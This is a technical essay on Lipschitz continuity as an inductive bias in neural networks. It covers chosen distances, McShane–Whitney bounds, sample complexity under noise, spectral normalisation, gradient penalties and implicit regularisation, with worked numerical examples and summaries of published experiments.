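Modular addition looks as rough as a random table when distance is measured on the number line, but almost as smooth as copying one input when it is measured on the circle. With one-hot codes, the Lipschitz constant does not distinguish addition, copying and the random table. Average sensitivity barely separates addition from the random table, since changing one input always changes the sum and changes the table's output about 98% of the time.

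The right distance depends on the task as well as on the inputs. Placing numbers round a circle in their usual order suits addition, but multiplication needs a different order. Multiplying by 31 modulo 61 sends 1 to 31 and 2 to 1, so neighbouring inputs land almost on opposite sides of the circle. Neighbours stay together if the nonzero numbers are instead arranged as successive powers of a number whose powers include them all. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, then return to 1. In this order, multiplying by 2 moves every number one place round the circle, so multiplication becomes a rotation, as addition is in the usual order.

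*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a learned distance can matter. It used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. A matrix M determines which differences between one-hot codes count most towards similarity. At first, M weights all positions equally. After each fit, the method replaces M with a matrix built from the average products of the predictor's slopes, so the inputs to which the predictor was most sensitive count for more in the next fit. The diagonal entries of that average add up to the predictor's geometric complexity.

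Every fit had zero training loss. With p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. By the end, the part of M that links a to b was constant along diagonals that wrap round, as the circle does. For multiplication, this pattern appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers by powers. An ordinary kernel machine also learned the task easily when they gave it a random matrix with this structure from the start. A kernel machine does not minimise the Lipschitz constant, but the experiment is strong evidence that the measure of similarity can determine whether a model succeeds on test data, even when it fits the training data perfectly either way.

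### Text and other discrete inputs

Language models have the same difficulty as the one-hot adder, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed list. A token's position in the list means nothing, and one-hot codes put "cat" as far from "kitten" as from "Tuesday". A token also can't change slightly, the way a photograph can become slightly brighter.

One solution is to define a distance between whole texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, as described by Brau and colleagues, use a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Bounding each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance guarantees that no change of up to a certain number of edits can alter the predicted label. This is useful against misspellings, but edit distance has much the same weakness as pixel distance. Inserting "not" into a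 film review takes very few edits and can reverse its verdict, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

Most language models instead turn each token into a learned list of numbers, its embedding. Word2Vec, an early method described in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025), trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with embeddings that are close together. This distance reflects how people use words, but "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts, so the output of a classifier that has to tell them apart may need to change sharply over the short distance between them.

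Jukić also penalised the first and second derivatives of the layers inside language models, which made the models more robust to small shifts in the word embeddings and to masked words. Masking is the more informative test because it changes the text itself, whereas a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word.

### Smoothness in a learned representation

Rosca and colleagues propose a general version of this approach. They ask why a network that can learn its own features should have to be smooth in a fixed distance such as the Euclidean one. Their alternative is to map each input x to a learned representation h(x) and require smoothness there:

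‖f(h(x₁)) − f(h(x₂))‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

In a suitable representation h, pictures of cats would be close to pictures of dogs even if their pixels had little in common. Rosca and colleagues say that h must keep the information relevant to the task and depend on both the data and the task, and they expect it will have to be learned.

Without further limits on h, the inequality excludes nothing. Multiplying h by a large number and making f undo the multiplication leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the right-hand side as large as desired. Even if the scale is fixed, h(x) can be the pair (x, B(x)), which keeps all the information in x. Fit B then returns the second number, so it is 1-Lipschitz in h and fits the three training points as well as before. A learner that chooses h from those points alone has the original problem again, because many representations are compatible with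 the data and they favour different functions.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with a task is as hard as solving the task. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a learner could classify any new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

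The proposal is more useful when h comes from other data. A representation trained on millions of unlabelled images, or on people's judgements of similarity, adds evidence that a small labelled training set lacks. The choice of h still needs to be justified, but that evidence can help justify it.

Recent work suggests that making a model smooth over small pixel distances can improve the learned distances meant to replace pixel distance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) measures the distance between images using CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. It tests whether these distances match people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. Further training to withstand small pixel changes brought both models closer to human judgements.

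CLIP and people can agree on which ordinary pictures are similar but disagree on other images. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose CLIP representation was very similar to that of a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". They required a similarity score of 0.6, although real photographs usually score about 0.3 against vague descriptions. The images they found varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs, and a phrase of random letters gave much the same result. A classifier that is smooth in CLIP's representation would have to treat many of these images alike, however different they look to people.

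## How far a Lipschitz bound narrows the functions that fit

If a learner has chosen a distance and knows that the true function is K-Lipschitz, the training data limit the function's value at every other input. The limits are tight near a training input and loose far from all of them. Even with the smallest K that allows a fit, infinitely many functions can fit the data.

### The two envelopes

Take any K-Lipschitz function f that passes through the training points (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Its value at a new input x differs from yᵢ by at most K·dist(x, xᵢ), so each training point gives f(x) a floor and a ceiling. The highest floor and the lowest ceiling are the ones that count:

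maxᵢ [yᵢ − K·dist(x, xᵢ)] ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ [yᵢ + K·dist(x, xᵢ)].

As x varies, the two sides trace out a lower and an upper envelope. Both envelopes are K-Lipschitz fits themselves, so no narrower range is possible. For the upper envelope, the proof has two steps:

- Moving x by a distance r changes each dist(x, xᵢ) by at most r. Each ceiling therefore moves by at most Kr, and so does the lowest ceiling.
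- At the training input xⱼ, one of the ceilings is exactly yⱼ. No other ceiling is lower, provided that the labels satisfy |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ K·dist(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This is the McShane–Whitney extension theorem, from two 1934 papers. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau, 2026) notes that it holds for any distance. Any weighted average of the two envelopes is also a K-Lipschitz fit, so f(x) can take any value between them.

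The condition on the labels also gives the smallest possible K, which is the steepest slope between any two training points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), the smallest K is 1. The table shows the values K-Lipschitz fits can take at two other inputs. Its last row uses the Lipschitz constant of fit B.

| K | Possible values at x = 0.5 | Possible values at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | no fit exists | no fit exists |
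| 1 | 0.5 only | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 |
| 32.4 | −15.2 to 16.2 | −31.4 to 33.4 |

The training data can show that a value of K is too small, but not that it is large enough. If fit B were the true function, K = 1 would be consistent with all three points, but the range it allows at x = 2.25 would exclude the true value, 6. Adding a fourth example at (2.25, 6) would raise the smallest possible K to about 6.7, still far below fit B's constant. The "known" K must therefore come from outside the training set.

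### Ties at the smallest K

With K = 1, the data determine the function completely between 0 and 1, where it has to climb as steeply as the limit allows. Between 1 and 3 it has slope to spare. The upper envelope there is a tent that rises to 2 at x = 2, and the lower envelope is the same tent upside down. Any curve between them with no slope above 1 fits. One such family is

1 + c·sin(2πx)/(2π), for any c between −1 and 1.

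When joined to the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), every member of this family has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the same as fit A. A preference for the smallest Lipschitz constant therefore favors fit A over fit B, but not over the tent or these waves. K must be at least as large as the slope between any two examples, so one steep pair in a large dataset can set K and leave the bound loose almost everywhere else.

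A penalty on the average squared slope over the interval breaks the tie. Between two neighbouring training inputs a and b, write the function as a straight line of slope s plus a remainder g that is zero at both ends. The integral of the squared slope is then

∫(s + g′)² dx = s²(b − a) + 2s∫g′ dx + ∫g′² dx.

The middle term is zero because ∫g′ dx = g(b) − g(a) = 0. The last term is positive unless g is zero everywhere, so the straight line is the only minimiser. From 0 to 3, the integral is 1 for fit A, 1 + c² for the waves and 3 for the tent.

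Penalizing the average squared slope fails with three or more inputs. For example, a function of three inputs could be flat except for a cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius r at one training point. Its squared slope on the spike is 1/r², over a volume of about 4.2r³, so the spike adds only about 4.2r to the integral. With a narrow enough spike at each training point, a function can fit any labels with almost no penalty and stay flat everywhere else. A bound on K rules out narrow spikes, although it handles ties worse than the average does. Oberman and Calder (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize*, cite work suggesting that when data are sparse, a penalty should use higher powers of the slope, which give the steepest places more weight. The Lipschitz constant is the extreme case because it depends only on the steepest slope.

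A stricter rule leaves only fit A in the running example. It also requires the smallest possible Lipschitz constant on every subinterval, given the function's values at that subinterval's endpoints.

### Distance to the nearest training point

At a distance r from the nearest training input, the lower and upper bounds set by that example are 2Kr apart, so two K-Lipschitz fits can differ there by at most 2Kr. Predicting the midpoint of the range of possible values gives an error of at most Kr, and no other prediction has a smaller worst-case error.

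To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with K = 1, every input must therefore lie within 0.1 of a training input. If distance is the largest difference in any one input number, each example covers a box of side 0.2. Covering all inputs with d numbers between 0 and 1 then takes 5ᵈ examples, which is about 9.8 million for ten input numbers and 10²¹⁴⁷ for a CIFAR-10 image. This equals the minimum number of bits given earlier for describing a K-Lipschitz function. Allowing an error of 0.25 would still require about 10⁹²⁵ examples for an image.

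No method can get the same guarantee from fewer examples. If every label is 0, a function with Lipschitz constant K could still take any value from −Kr to Kr at an input whose nearest example is a distance r away. Keeping r small for every input requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

A guarantee at every input may be more than anyone needs, but the average error has a similar problem. Statisticians describe it by the minimax rate, which is how fast the expected error of the best possible method falls with the number of examples n, when the true function is the worst one in the class for that method. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) takes the rate for K-Lipschitz functions from a 1982 theorem by Charles Stone. With noisy labels and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube,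 the expected squared error is on the order of

n^(−2/(2+d)).

Halving the squared error then takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many examples, where d is the number of inputs. That is about 3 times as many with one input, 64 times with ten, and roughly 10⁴⁶³ times with 3,072.

Other assumptions about the noise or the inputs help only partly. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves a faster rate for some kinds of bounded noise, but the rate's exponent still depends on d. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) covers a family of input distributions that includes the bell curve, and gives methods that attain the best possible rate even when the number of examples is less than exponential in the dimension. With so few examples, the best possible error may still be large.

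The usual reply is that real data occupy far fewer dimensions than their raw format has. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of m dimensions, m replaces d in these rates. Oberman and Calder assume such a surface but don't measure m. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 10 dimensions for photographs of one class. In ten dimensions, 3¹⁰ or 59,049 perfectly placed examples, about as many as CIFAR-10 has images, would guarantee an error of at most 1/6 on a unit cube with K = 1. That is still a weak guarantee for so much data, and it covers only inputs on the surface. I think the reply is only a partial answer, because it makes the required number of examples attainable but still large.

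### What noise does to K

So far the labels have been exact. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and one has label 0 and the other label 1, any function that fits both has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. Because K is global, this also loosens the bound far from the pair. Adding one mislabelled example at (1.01, 0) to the three training points raises the smallest possible K from 1 to 100, and the range of possible values at x = 2 widens from [0, 2] to [−99, 99].

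A learner can instead keep K small and miss some labels. With K = 1, the predictions for the close pair can differ by at most 0.01, so their average error is at least 0.495. The learner can balance a close fit against a small K by minimising the average loss plus λK, where λ sets how heavily steepness is penalised.

The result depends on the loss. For the close pair alone, let t be the difference between the two predictions, so that K = 100t. With absolute error, the total is (1 − t)/2 + 100λt, which is linear in t, so the minimum is at t = 0 or t = 1. The learner fits both labels exactly if λ is below 0.005 and predicts the same value for both if λ is above 0.005. With squared error, the total is (1 − t)²/4 + 100λt, and for λ below 0.005 the minimum is at t = 1 − 200λ. A λ of 0.001 then lowers K from 100 to 80, while absolute error would leave it at 100.

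Sanjuan and colleagues prove general versions of both results. With absolute error, an exact fit can remain optimal under any penalty below a threshold that depends on the data. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, any positive penalty lowers K unless the labels are all equal. A learner who suspects noise in every label would therefore have reason to avoid combining absolute error with a small penalty, because the penalty may have no effect.

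### Convergence as the data grow

Oberman and Calder prove, in two cases, what happens to such a learner as the number of examples grows. Their penalty is zero until K exceeds a threshold L₀, and λ(K − L₀) after that.

In the first case, the labels are clean and the true function's Lipschitz constant is at most L₀. Every minimiser then fits the training data exactly and has a constant of at most L₀. There are usually many minimisers, but at any point each differs from the true function by at most 2L₀ times the distance to the nearest example. With n examples on an m-dimensional surface, the largest such distance shrinks roughly as (log n / n)^(1/m). Whichever minimiser the learner picks therefore converges to the true function on the surface as n grows.

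In the second case, some labels are wrong, and the labelling function is steeper than L₀. The solutions then converge to the function that best balances loss against steepness over the whole data distribution, rather than to the labels. That function is unique on the surface, and for suitable losses the mean squared gap to it is at most on the order of (log n / n)^(1/(m+2)). Away from the surface, equally good solutions can still differ, however much data the learner has.

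Oberman and Calder illustrate the second case with a thought experiment. They start with a dataset whose Lipschitz constant is 1, make 100 copies of each example, shift each copy by a small distance ε, and change a few labels at random. This raises the Lipschitz constant to the order of 1/ε. They expect a learner with L₀ = 1 to recover roughly the original function and not fit the changed labels. In a one-dimensional example with 10% of the labels corrupted, the Lipschitz penalty corrected the errors, while a penalty on the average squared slope corrected them less well.

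The second theorem covers less than this example suggests, because it treats the wrong labels as part of one fixed function with a finite Lipschitz constant. If each new data point could independently get a wrong label, points with conflicting labels would appear ever closer together, and no finite constant would be large enough to fit them all.

Both theorems are also about the exact minimiser among all functions. The proofs don't involve the network's weights, and they assume that the network is large enough and that training succeeds. The rates therefore don't depend on the number of layers, as Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, a later version of the work. They add that the rates don't overcome the curse of dimensionality.

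### A formula that needs no training

*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the predictor, which avoids the training problem. With exact labels, the predictor is the midpoint of the two envelopes, which depends on K. For the three training points, the midpoint is fit A when K = 1. When K = 2, it stays at 0 until x = 0.25, rises with slope 2 to 1 at x = 0.75, and is flat from there to x = 3.

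With noisy labels the midpoint alone fails, as does any exact fit. Its error at a training input equals that label's noise, and with bell-curve noise the largest error grows without limit as examples accumulate. The formula therefore averages first. For a 1-Lipschitz target and a chosen accuracy ε, it works in three steps:

1. Split the examples into a reference block and an averaging block.
2. Around each reference input xₖ, average about 1/ε² labels from the averaging block whose inputs lie within ε/2. Call the result Vₖ.
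3. Predict ½ minₖ[Vₖ + dist(x, xₖ)] + ½ maxₖ[Vₖ − dist(x, xₖ)].

For ε = 0.1, step 2 averages 100 labels within a distance of 0.05, which cuts the typical noise to a tenth. The true function can't change by more than 0.05 over that distance. The predictor is always 1-Lipschitz. With high probability, its largest error over all inputs is ε times a factor that depends on the noise and grows very slowly with the size of the reference block.

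Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of ε^−(d+2) examples, or ε^−2 labels at each of ε^−d places, and this matches Stone's rate for the largest error. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains, but the formula removes the doubt about whether training has found a good minimiser. For two common distances, Hong and colleagues also show that a ReLU network can compute the formula exactly, with a number of nonzero weights proportional to the number of examples.

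Their own experiments suggest that ordinary networks are accurate for reasons other than the bound on K. They drew random smooth functions of two inputs, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and gave each method 50 exact examples. Over 20 runs, the formula's mean squared error was 0.0026. An ordinary ReLU network with 64 units per hidden layer and no limit on K had an error of 0.00006, about 43 times lower, although its measured Lipschitz constant was slightly higher (1.11, against 1.03 for the formula). Many functions with a constant near 1 fit 50 points, and the network's other inductive biases evidently led it to a better one than the formula's midpoint. The targets were gentle S-shaped curves, which probably suited the network.

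### Accurate networks with bounded constants

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, prove that if the target is smooth enough, a trained network can reach the best possible accuracy as data accumulate without needing an ever larger K. They minimise squared error plus a penalty on a refined product bound, which uses the fact that two ReLUs with exactly opposite inputs can't both be on. This makes the bound exact for some networks. For the two-unit network that computes fit A, the bound would still be 2, because both units can be on together.

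"Smooth enough" here has its calculus meaning. Let s be, roughly, the number of bounded derivatives the target has. If s is greater than d/2 + 1, the expected squared error of the penalised network is at most on the order of

n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate for such functions. The expected Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed number as both the data and the depth grow.

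The condition on s excludes functions that are merely Lipschitz, which have s = 1, in every dimension. It requires s above 6 for ten inputs and above 1,537 for 3,072 inputs. In return, the exponent's size is greater than 1/2 for every d, so the error falls faster than 1/√n. The theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality by assuming this many derivatives, and the bound on K contributes nothing to that. The fixed number can also be extremely large, as one of the constants in the proof has more than a trillion digits with two inputs.

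The simulations are more encouraging about the size of K. Shi and colleagues trained small networks, eight units wide, on 500 noisy examples of three wavy functions, with one or two inputs and four noise levels. They repeated each of the 24 settings 100 times and measured sensitivity as the steepest slope over short steps from a fine grid of inputs. The penalty lowered average sensitivity by 31% to 75% in every setting, and brought it closer to the true function's sensitivity in 23 of the 24.

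The penalised networks had a lower average error than the unpenalised ones in all 12 settings with two inputs, but a slightly higher average error in 10 of the 12 settings with one input. In the noisiest two-input test of a product of cosines, the penalty reduced sensitivity from 31.7 to 8.1, against a true value of 6.3, and reduced the mean squared error from 0.054 to 0.046. For a sum of sine waves with two inputs, the penalty made the networks flatter than the true function at every noise level, but they were still more accurate than the unpenalised ones.

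## How a network is made to prefer smooth functions

A limit on the Lipschitz constant K affects which function a network learns only if training enforces the limit or favours small values of K. Researchers can do this by capping the norms of the weight matrices or by adding a penalty for steepness to the training loss. Even without these measures, ordinary training tends to keep functions fairly smooth because of how the weights are initialised and how gradient descent changes them.

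### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation is the best-known hard constraint. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* for pairs of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output. If the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly, that slope can be zero, and the generator stops learning. Miyato and colleagues therefore limited K to keep training stable, not to follow Occam's razor.

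The method divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖₂. Every layer then has spectral norm 1, so by the product bound a ReLU network is 1-Lipschitz. Computing ‖W‖₂ exactly at every training step would be slow, so the software estimates it with one round of the power method per step, starting from a unit vector u saved from the previous step. It multiplies u by W, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies that by W's transpose. The software then divides W by the length of the final vector, which is the estimate of ‖W‖₂, and saves the vector's direction as the next u.

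Suppose W triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, so that ‖W‖₂ is 3, and u starts with equal entries. The estimate is 2.86 after the first round and 2.998 after the second. Because the estimate never exceeds the true norm, dividing W by it can leave a norm slightly above 1, which here is about 1.05 after the first round.

Dividing W by ‖W‖₂ is part of the network's computation, so it also changes the gradient. Miyato and colleagues show that the gradient for W is the ordinary gradient minus a correction along the direction that W stretches most, then divided by ‖W‖₂. The correction discourages a layer from becoming sensitive in only one direction.

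Projection does not change the gradient. Gouk and colleagues, whose method Rosca and colleagues describe, take an ordinary gradient step and then rescale the weight matrix. To cap its norm at c, they replace W with W/max(1, ‖W‖₂/c), which leaves W unchanged if the norm is already below c.

The guarantee is only approximate for the convolutional layers of image networks, which slide a small filter across the image. Miyato and colleagues arrange the filter's weights as a matrix and compute the norm of that matrix, not the norm of the whole sliding operation. A 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has norm 1 by this calculation, but it triples every value in the interior of a uniform grey image.

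### Functions that a limit on every layer excludes

Capping every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 excludes some functions that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute |x| if its input weights w and output weights a are vectors of length at most 1. Its slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. A slope of 1 requires a = w and a slope of −1 requires a = −w, so the network cannot have both.

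The GroupSort activation function, which Luo and colleagues review, solves this problem by sorting a layer's outputs within small groups instead of setting negative values to zero. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). Output weights of −1/√2 and 1/√2 then return |x|, and both layers have norm 1.

Division also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. If a matrix stretches three directions by 4, 1 and 0.5, halving it to bring the largest factor down to 2 leaves 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Newhouse and colleagues designed a "spectral cap" that aims to lower only the largest factor, leaving 2, 1 and 0.5. Computing the factors exactly would be slow, so they approximate the cap with polynomials such as x − αx³, which reduce large factors much more than small ones.

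They also found that the choice of optimiser matters. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix's norm w can grow no further once

w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ.

Muon limits the norm of each update, so a weight decay of λ = 0.1 caps every matrix's norm at 10. The more common optimiser AdamW doesn't limit its updates this way. Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 image classifiers and 800 small transformers with various constraints, and Muon consistently reached both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

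### Penalties on norms and gradients

A penalty leaves every function available but makes steep ones cost more. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty, from 2017, adds (λ/2)(‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²) to the loss. The weights alone determine it, so it applies pressure over the whole input space. A gradient penalty instead measures the slope at chosen inputs. Rosca and colleagues write the penalised loss as

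L(θ) + λ·E[(‖∇ₓf(x; θ)‖₂² − K²)²],

where L is the training loss and E is an average over those inputs. They can be training examples or points near them. For generative models, they are often random points on the straight lines between real and generated images.

When K is above 0, this formula penalises slopes gentler than K as well as steeper ones. Suppose K is 1 and the average covers the whole interval from 0 to 3. Fit A has slope 0 on two thirds of the interval, so its average penalty is 2/3. The tent-shaped fit, which rises to 2 at x = 2 and then falls, has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, so its penalty is 0. With K = 0, the average penalty is 1/3 for fit A and 1 for the tent, so fit A is preferred instead.

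The penalty covers only the chosen inputs, so a network can move its steep parts elsewhere. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained a network to draw a cat when an extra input t was 0 and a circle when t was 1. They penalised the squared slope with respect to t at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. The network became flat at both values and changed from cat to circle between t = 0 and t = 1/3.

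Gradient penalties also slow training, since computing an input gradient takes an extra forward and backward pass through the network. When Dherin and colleagues penalised geometric complexity directly in an image classifier, training took so long that they ran each setting only once and stopped before test accuracy had peaked.

### Learning the limit

Liu and colleagues' method, Lip-MLP, penalises a bound that holds for every input. Each layer i has a learned limit cᵢ. If the absolute values in a row of the weight matrix add up to more than cᵢ, the layer scales that row down until they add up to cᵢ. When distance is measured as the largest change in any one number, a layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest row total, so the product of the limits bounds K for the whole network. The training loss includes a penalty of α × c₁ × c₂ × … × c_L, so training lowers the limits until lowering them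 further would increase the fitting error by more than it reduces the penalty.

The limit is learned because nobody knows the right K in advance. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed limit loose enough for one pair of shapes was too tight for another.

Multiplying the layers' limits also accounts for depth. Five layers with norm 2 have a product bound of 32 and ten have a bound of 1,024, while the sum of squared norms only rises from 20 to 40. In tests, the spectral penalty affected five-layer and ten-layer networks differently at the same strength, while the product penalty was more consistent. Penalising the logarithm of the product worked badly because the logarithm can fall indefinitely. In one network, a layer's limit was still falling after a week of training.

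They also trained networks to reconstruct handwritten digits. Compared with no penalty, Lip-MLP barely changed the mean squared Jacobian norm over the training data (1.009 against 1.021) but cut the largest value from 23.7 to 9.4, as one would expect from a penalty on a worst-case bound. Ordinary weight decay reduced the largest value only to 21.2. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Kuang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also trained networks to keep versions of the product bound small.

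### Layer limits and gradient penalties on two moons

Rosca and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a four-layer network on 50 points for 100 iterations. Holding every layer's norm at 1 made the network much less accurate than an unconstrained one. Loosening the limit or rescaling the data improved the fit. The network with the gradient penalty also fitted well.

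To see where each method reduced the slope of the function, they divided the input space into 2,500 small squares. In each square they drew 2,500 random pairs of points and recorded the steepest slope between any pair. Spectral normalisation reduced the slope everywhere, including in regions with no data. The gradient penalty reduced it mainly around the training points and let the spectral norms of individual layers vary.

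A limit of 1 probably causes trouble partly because it keeps the logits small. If two points from different classes are 0.4 apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can give them scores at most 0.4 apart, such as 0.2 and −0.2. These correspond to probabilities of 55% and 45%, so the loss stays high even though both points are classified correctly. Small logits therefore don't explain the poor accuracy, which may be due to the functions that a layerwise limit excludes. After only 100 iterations, it is also unclear whether the network is unable to fit the data or just slow to do so.

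### Smoothness as a side effect of training

The family A(x) + c sin(2πx) illustrates how training can favour smoothness without a constraint or penalty designed for it. Gradient descent leaves c at its initial value, so initializing c near zero gives a result close to fit A. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, moves c to zero from any initial value. But both effects depend on how the family is written. If the parameter were b = 5 − c, small values of b would give fit B. In a neural network, small weights favour smooth functions, because a network whose weights are all zero outputs a constant.

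Dherin and colleagues examined randomly initialised ReLU networks with 150,528 inputs, 1,000 outputs and between 1 and 64 layers. With standard initial weights and zero biases, the networks started close to the zero function, and deeper ones started closer. Their geometric complexity also approached zero as depth increased. Theory partly explains this, since under certain technical conditions a random network converges to a constant function as layers are added. The change during training has only been observed. In their experiment with ten points from a parabola, geometric complexity grew gradually as the fit improved.

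For weight decay, part of the link to smoothness follows from the definitions. In a linear model Ax + b, the usual penalty on squared weights equals the geometric complexity exactly. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian at an input is the product of the weight matrices with the rows for switched-off units set to zero. Dherin and colleagues argue that smaller weights are likely to make this product smaller. A short calculation gives a firmer statement. A matrix's spectral norm is at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a product of L positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. If the squared weights of all L layers add up to S, then

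K ≤ (S/L)^(L/2).

The two-unit network that computes fit A has S = 4 and L = 2, so this bound is 2. For x between 0 and 3, the one-unit network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes the same function with S = 2, and its bound is 1. Weight decay therefore favours the one-unit network. But it only lowers an upper bound on K, which does not guarantee a smoother function.

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, three times at each setting. They tried weight decay, the spectral penalty and a "flatness" penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters. Geometric complexity fell as each penalty became stronger.

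### The error in gradient descent

The flatness penalty matters because ordinary gradient descent approximately contains it. A gradient step moves the parameters a finite distance h in the direction of the current slope, although the slope changes along the way. Earlier work by Barrett and Dherin showed that the steps follow more closely the smooth downhill path of a modified loss,

L + (h/4)‖∇_θ L‖²,

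where h is the learning rate. The loss L = θ²/2 shows how well this works. With h = 0.2, one gradient step multiplies θ by 0.8. Following the original loss continuously for a time of 0.2 multiplies θ by 0.819, while following the modified loss multiplies it by 0.803.

The extra term involves gradients with respect to the parameters, so it takes two more steps to connect it to input smoothness. First, each example's loss gradient is its prediction error times the gradient of the network's output, summed over outputs. A small loss gradient can therefore reflect small output gradients, but it can also reflect small errors or contributions that cancel. Second, Dherin and colleagues prove that

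‖∇ₓf‖²_F ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖²_F / (T₁² + … + T_L²).

Each T depends on a layer's spectral norm, the size of its input and the sensitivity of the layers before it. The inequality always holds, but reducing the parameter gradients during training also pushes the input gradients down only if the sum of the squared Ts shrinks more slowly than ‖∇_θ f‖²_F.

A linear model w·x + b with one output shows how this can fail. Its parameter gradient is (x, 1), which doesn't depend on w, and T₁² is (1 + ‖x‖²)/‖w‖². The inequality then reduces to ‖w‖² ≤ ‖w‖², which holds for every w and so doesn't constrain it. The modified loss also has the same value for fits A and B in the one-parameter family, because the loss gradient is zero for every c.

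Dherin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism works in real networks by training ResNet18 classifiers. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2 and, separately, the batch size (the number of images used in each step) from 8 to 1,024. All the networks reached zero training loss, but higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity, as the theory predicts. They found similar results on MNIST and with the Adam optimiser.

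These experiments support the prediction but don't isolate the cause, since a higher learning rate or a smaller batch also changes training in other ways. The flatness experiment is more direct because it adds the same term explicitly. At a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent implicitly applies the term with a coefficient of 0.005, and the added penalties used coefficients from 1 to 20 times that size.

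### Smoothing also changes optimisation

A smoothness constraint also affects optimisation, so it can improve results by changing how the weights move during training. Rosca and colleagues found that spectral normalisation of discriminators worked when momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, was low, but performed poorly when it was high.

Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their networks learned to play Atari games by estimating the future reward from each possible action. The researchers normalised only the second-to-last layer and averaged scores over 54 games, on a scale where 100 is human level. The mean score of DQN, a standard agent, rose from 358 to 720. That of C51, a stronger agent, rose from 779 to 1,073, which is higher than the 855 scored by Rainbow, an agent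 that adds several other improvements to C51.

Smoothness explained little of this gain. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the researchers trained 2,400 agents and recorded the steepest input gradient each network had over 100,000 steps of play. Normalised networks were often no smoother than ordinary ones, and some were less smooth. Smoothness correlated strongly with performance in Space Invaders but not at all in Breakout. A carefully tuned gradient penalty generally lowered scores and at best made no difference. There is also little reason to expect the true values to be smooth. In Pong, a small change in the ball's position near the paddle can decide whether the player loses the point.

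They then left the network's function unconstrained and changed only the updates. In one version, they divided the gradients by the layers' spectral norms before passing them to Adam. This recovered the gain from spectral normalisation. It even helped when they used the norms of all the hidden layers, where spectral normalisation itself failed to train.

It is surprising that dividing the gradients should matter, because Adam already divides each weight's average gradient v by a running measure of its size, √s. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ρ is the product of the spectral norms, dividing every gradient by ρ turns the step into

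(v/ρ)/(√s/ρ + ε) = v/(√s + ρε).

In Adam, the only lasting effect of dividing the gradients by ρ is to multiply ε by ρ. With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 10, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by 0.5 times the learning rate per step instead of 0.91 times. With a gradient of 0.01, it moves by 0.91 times instead of 0.99 times. Weights with small gradients slow down most, which makes Adam behave more like plain gradient descent. Multiplying ε by ρ directly gave similar results.

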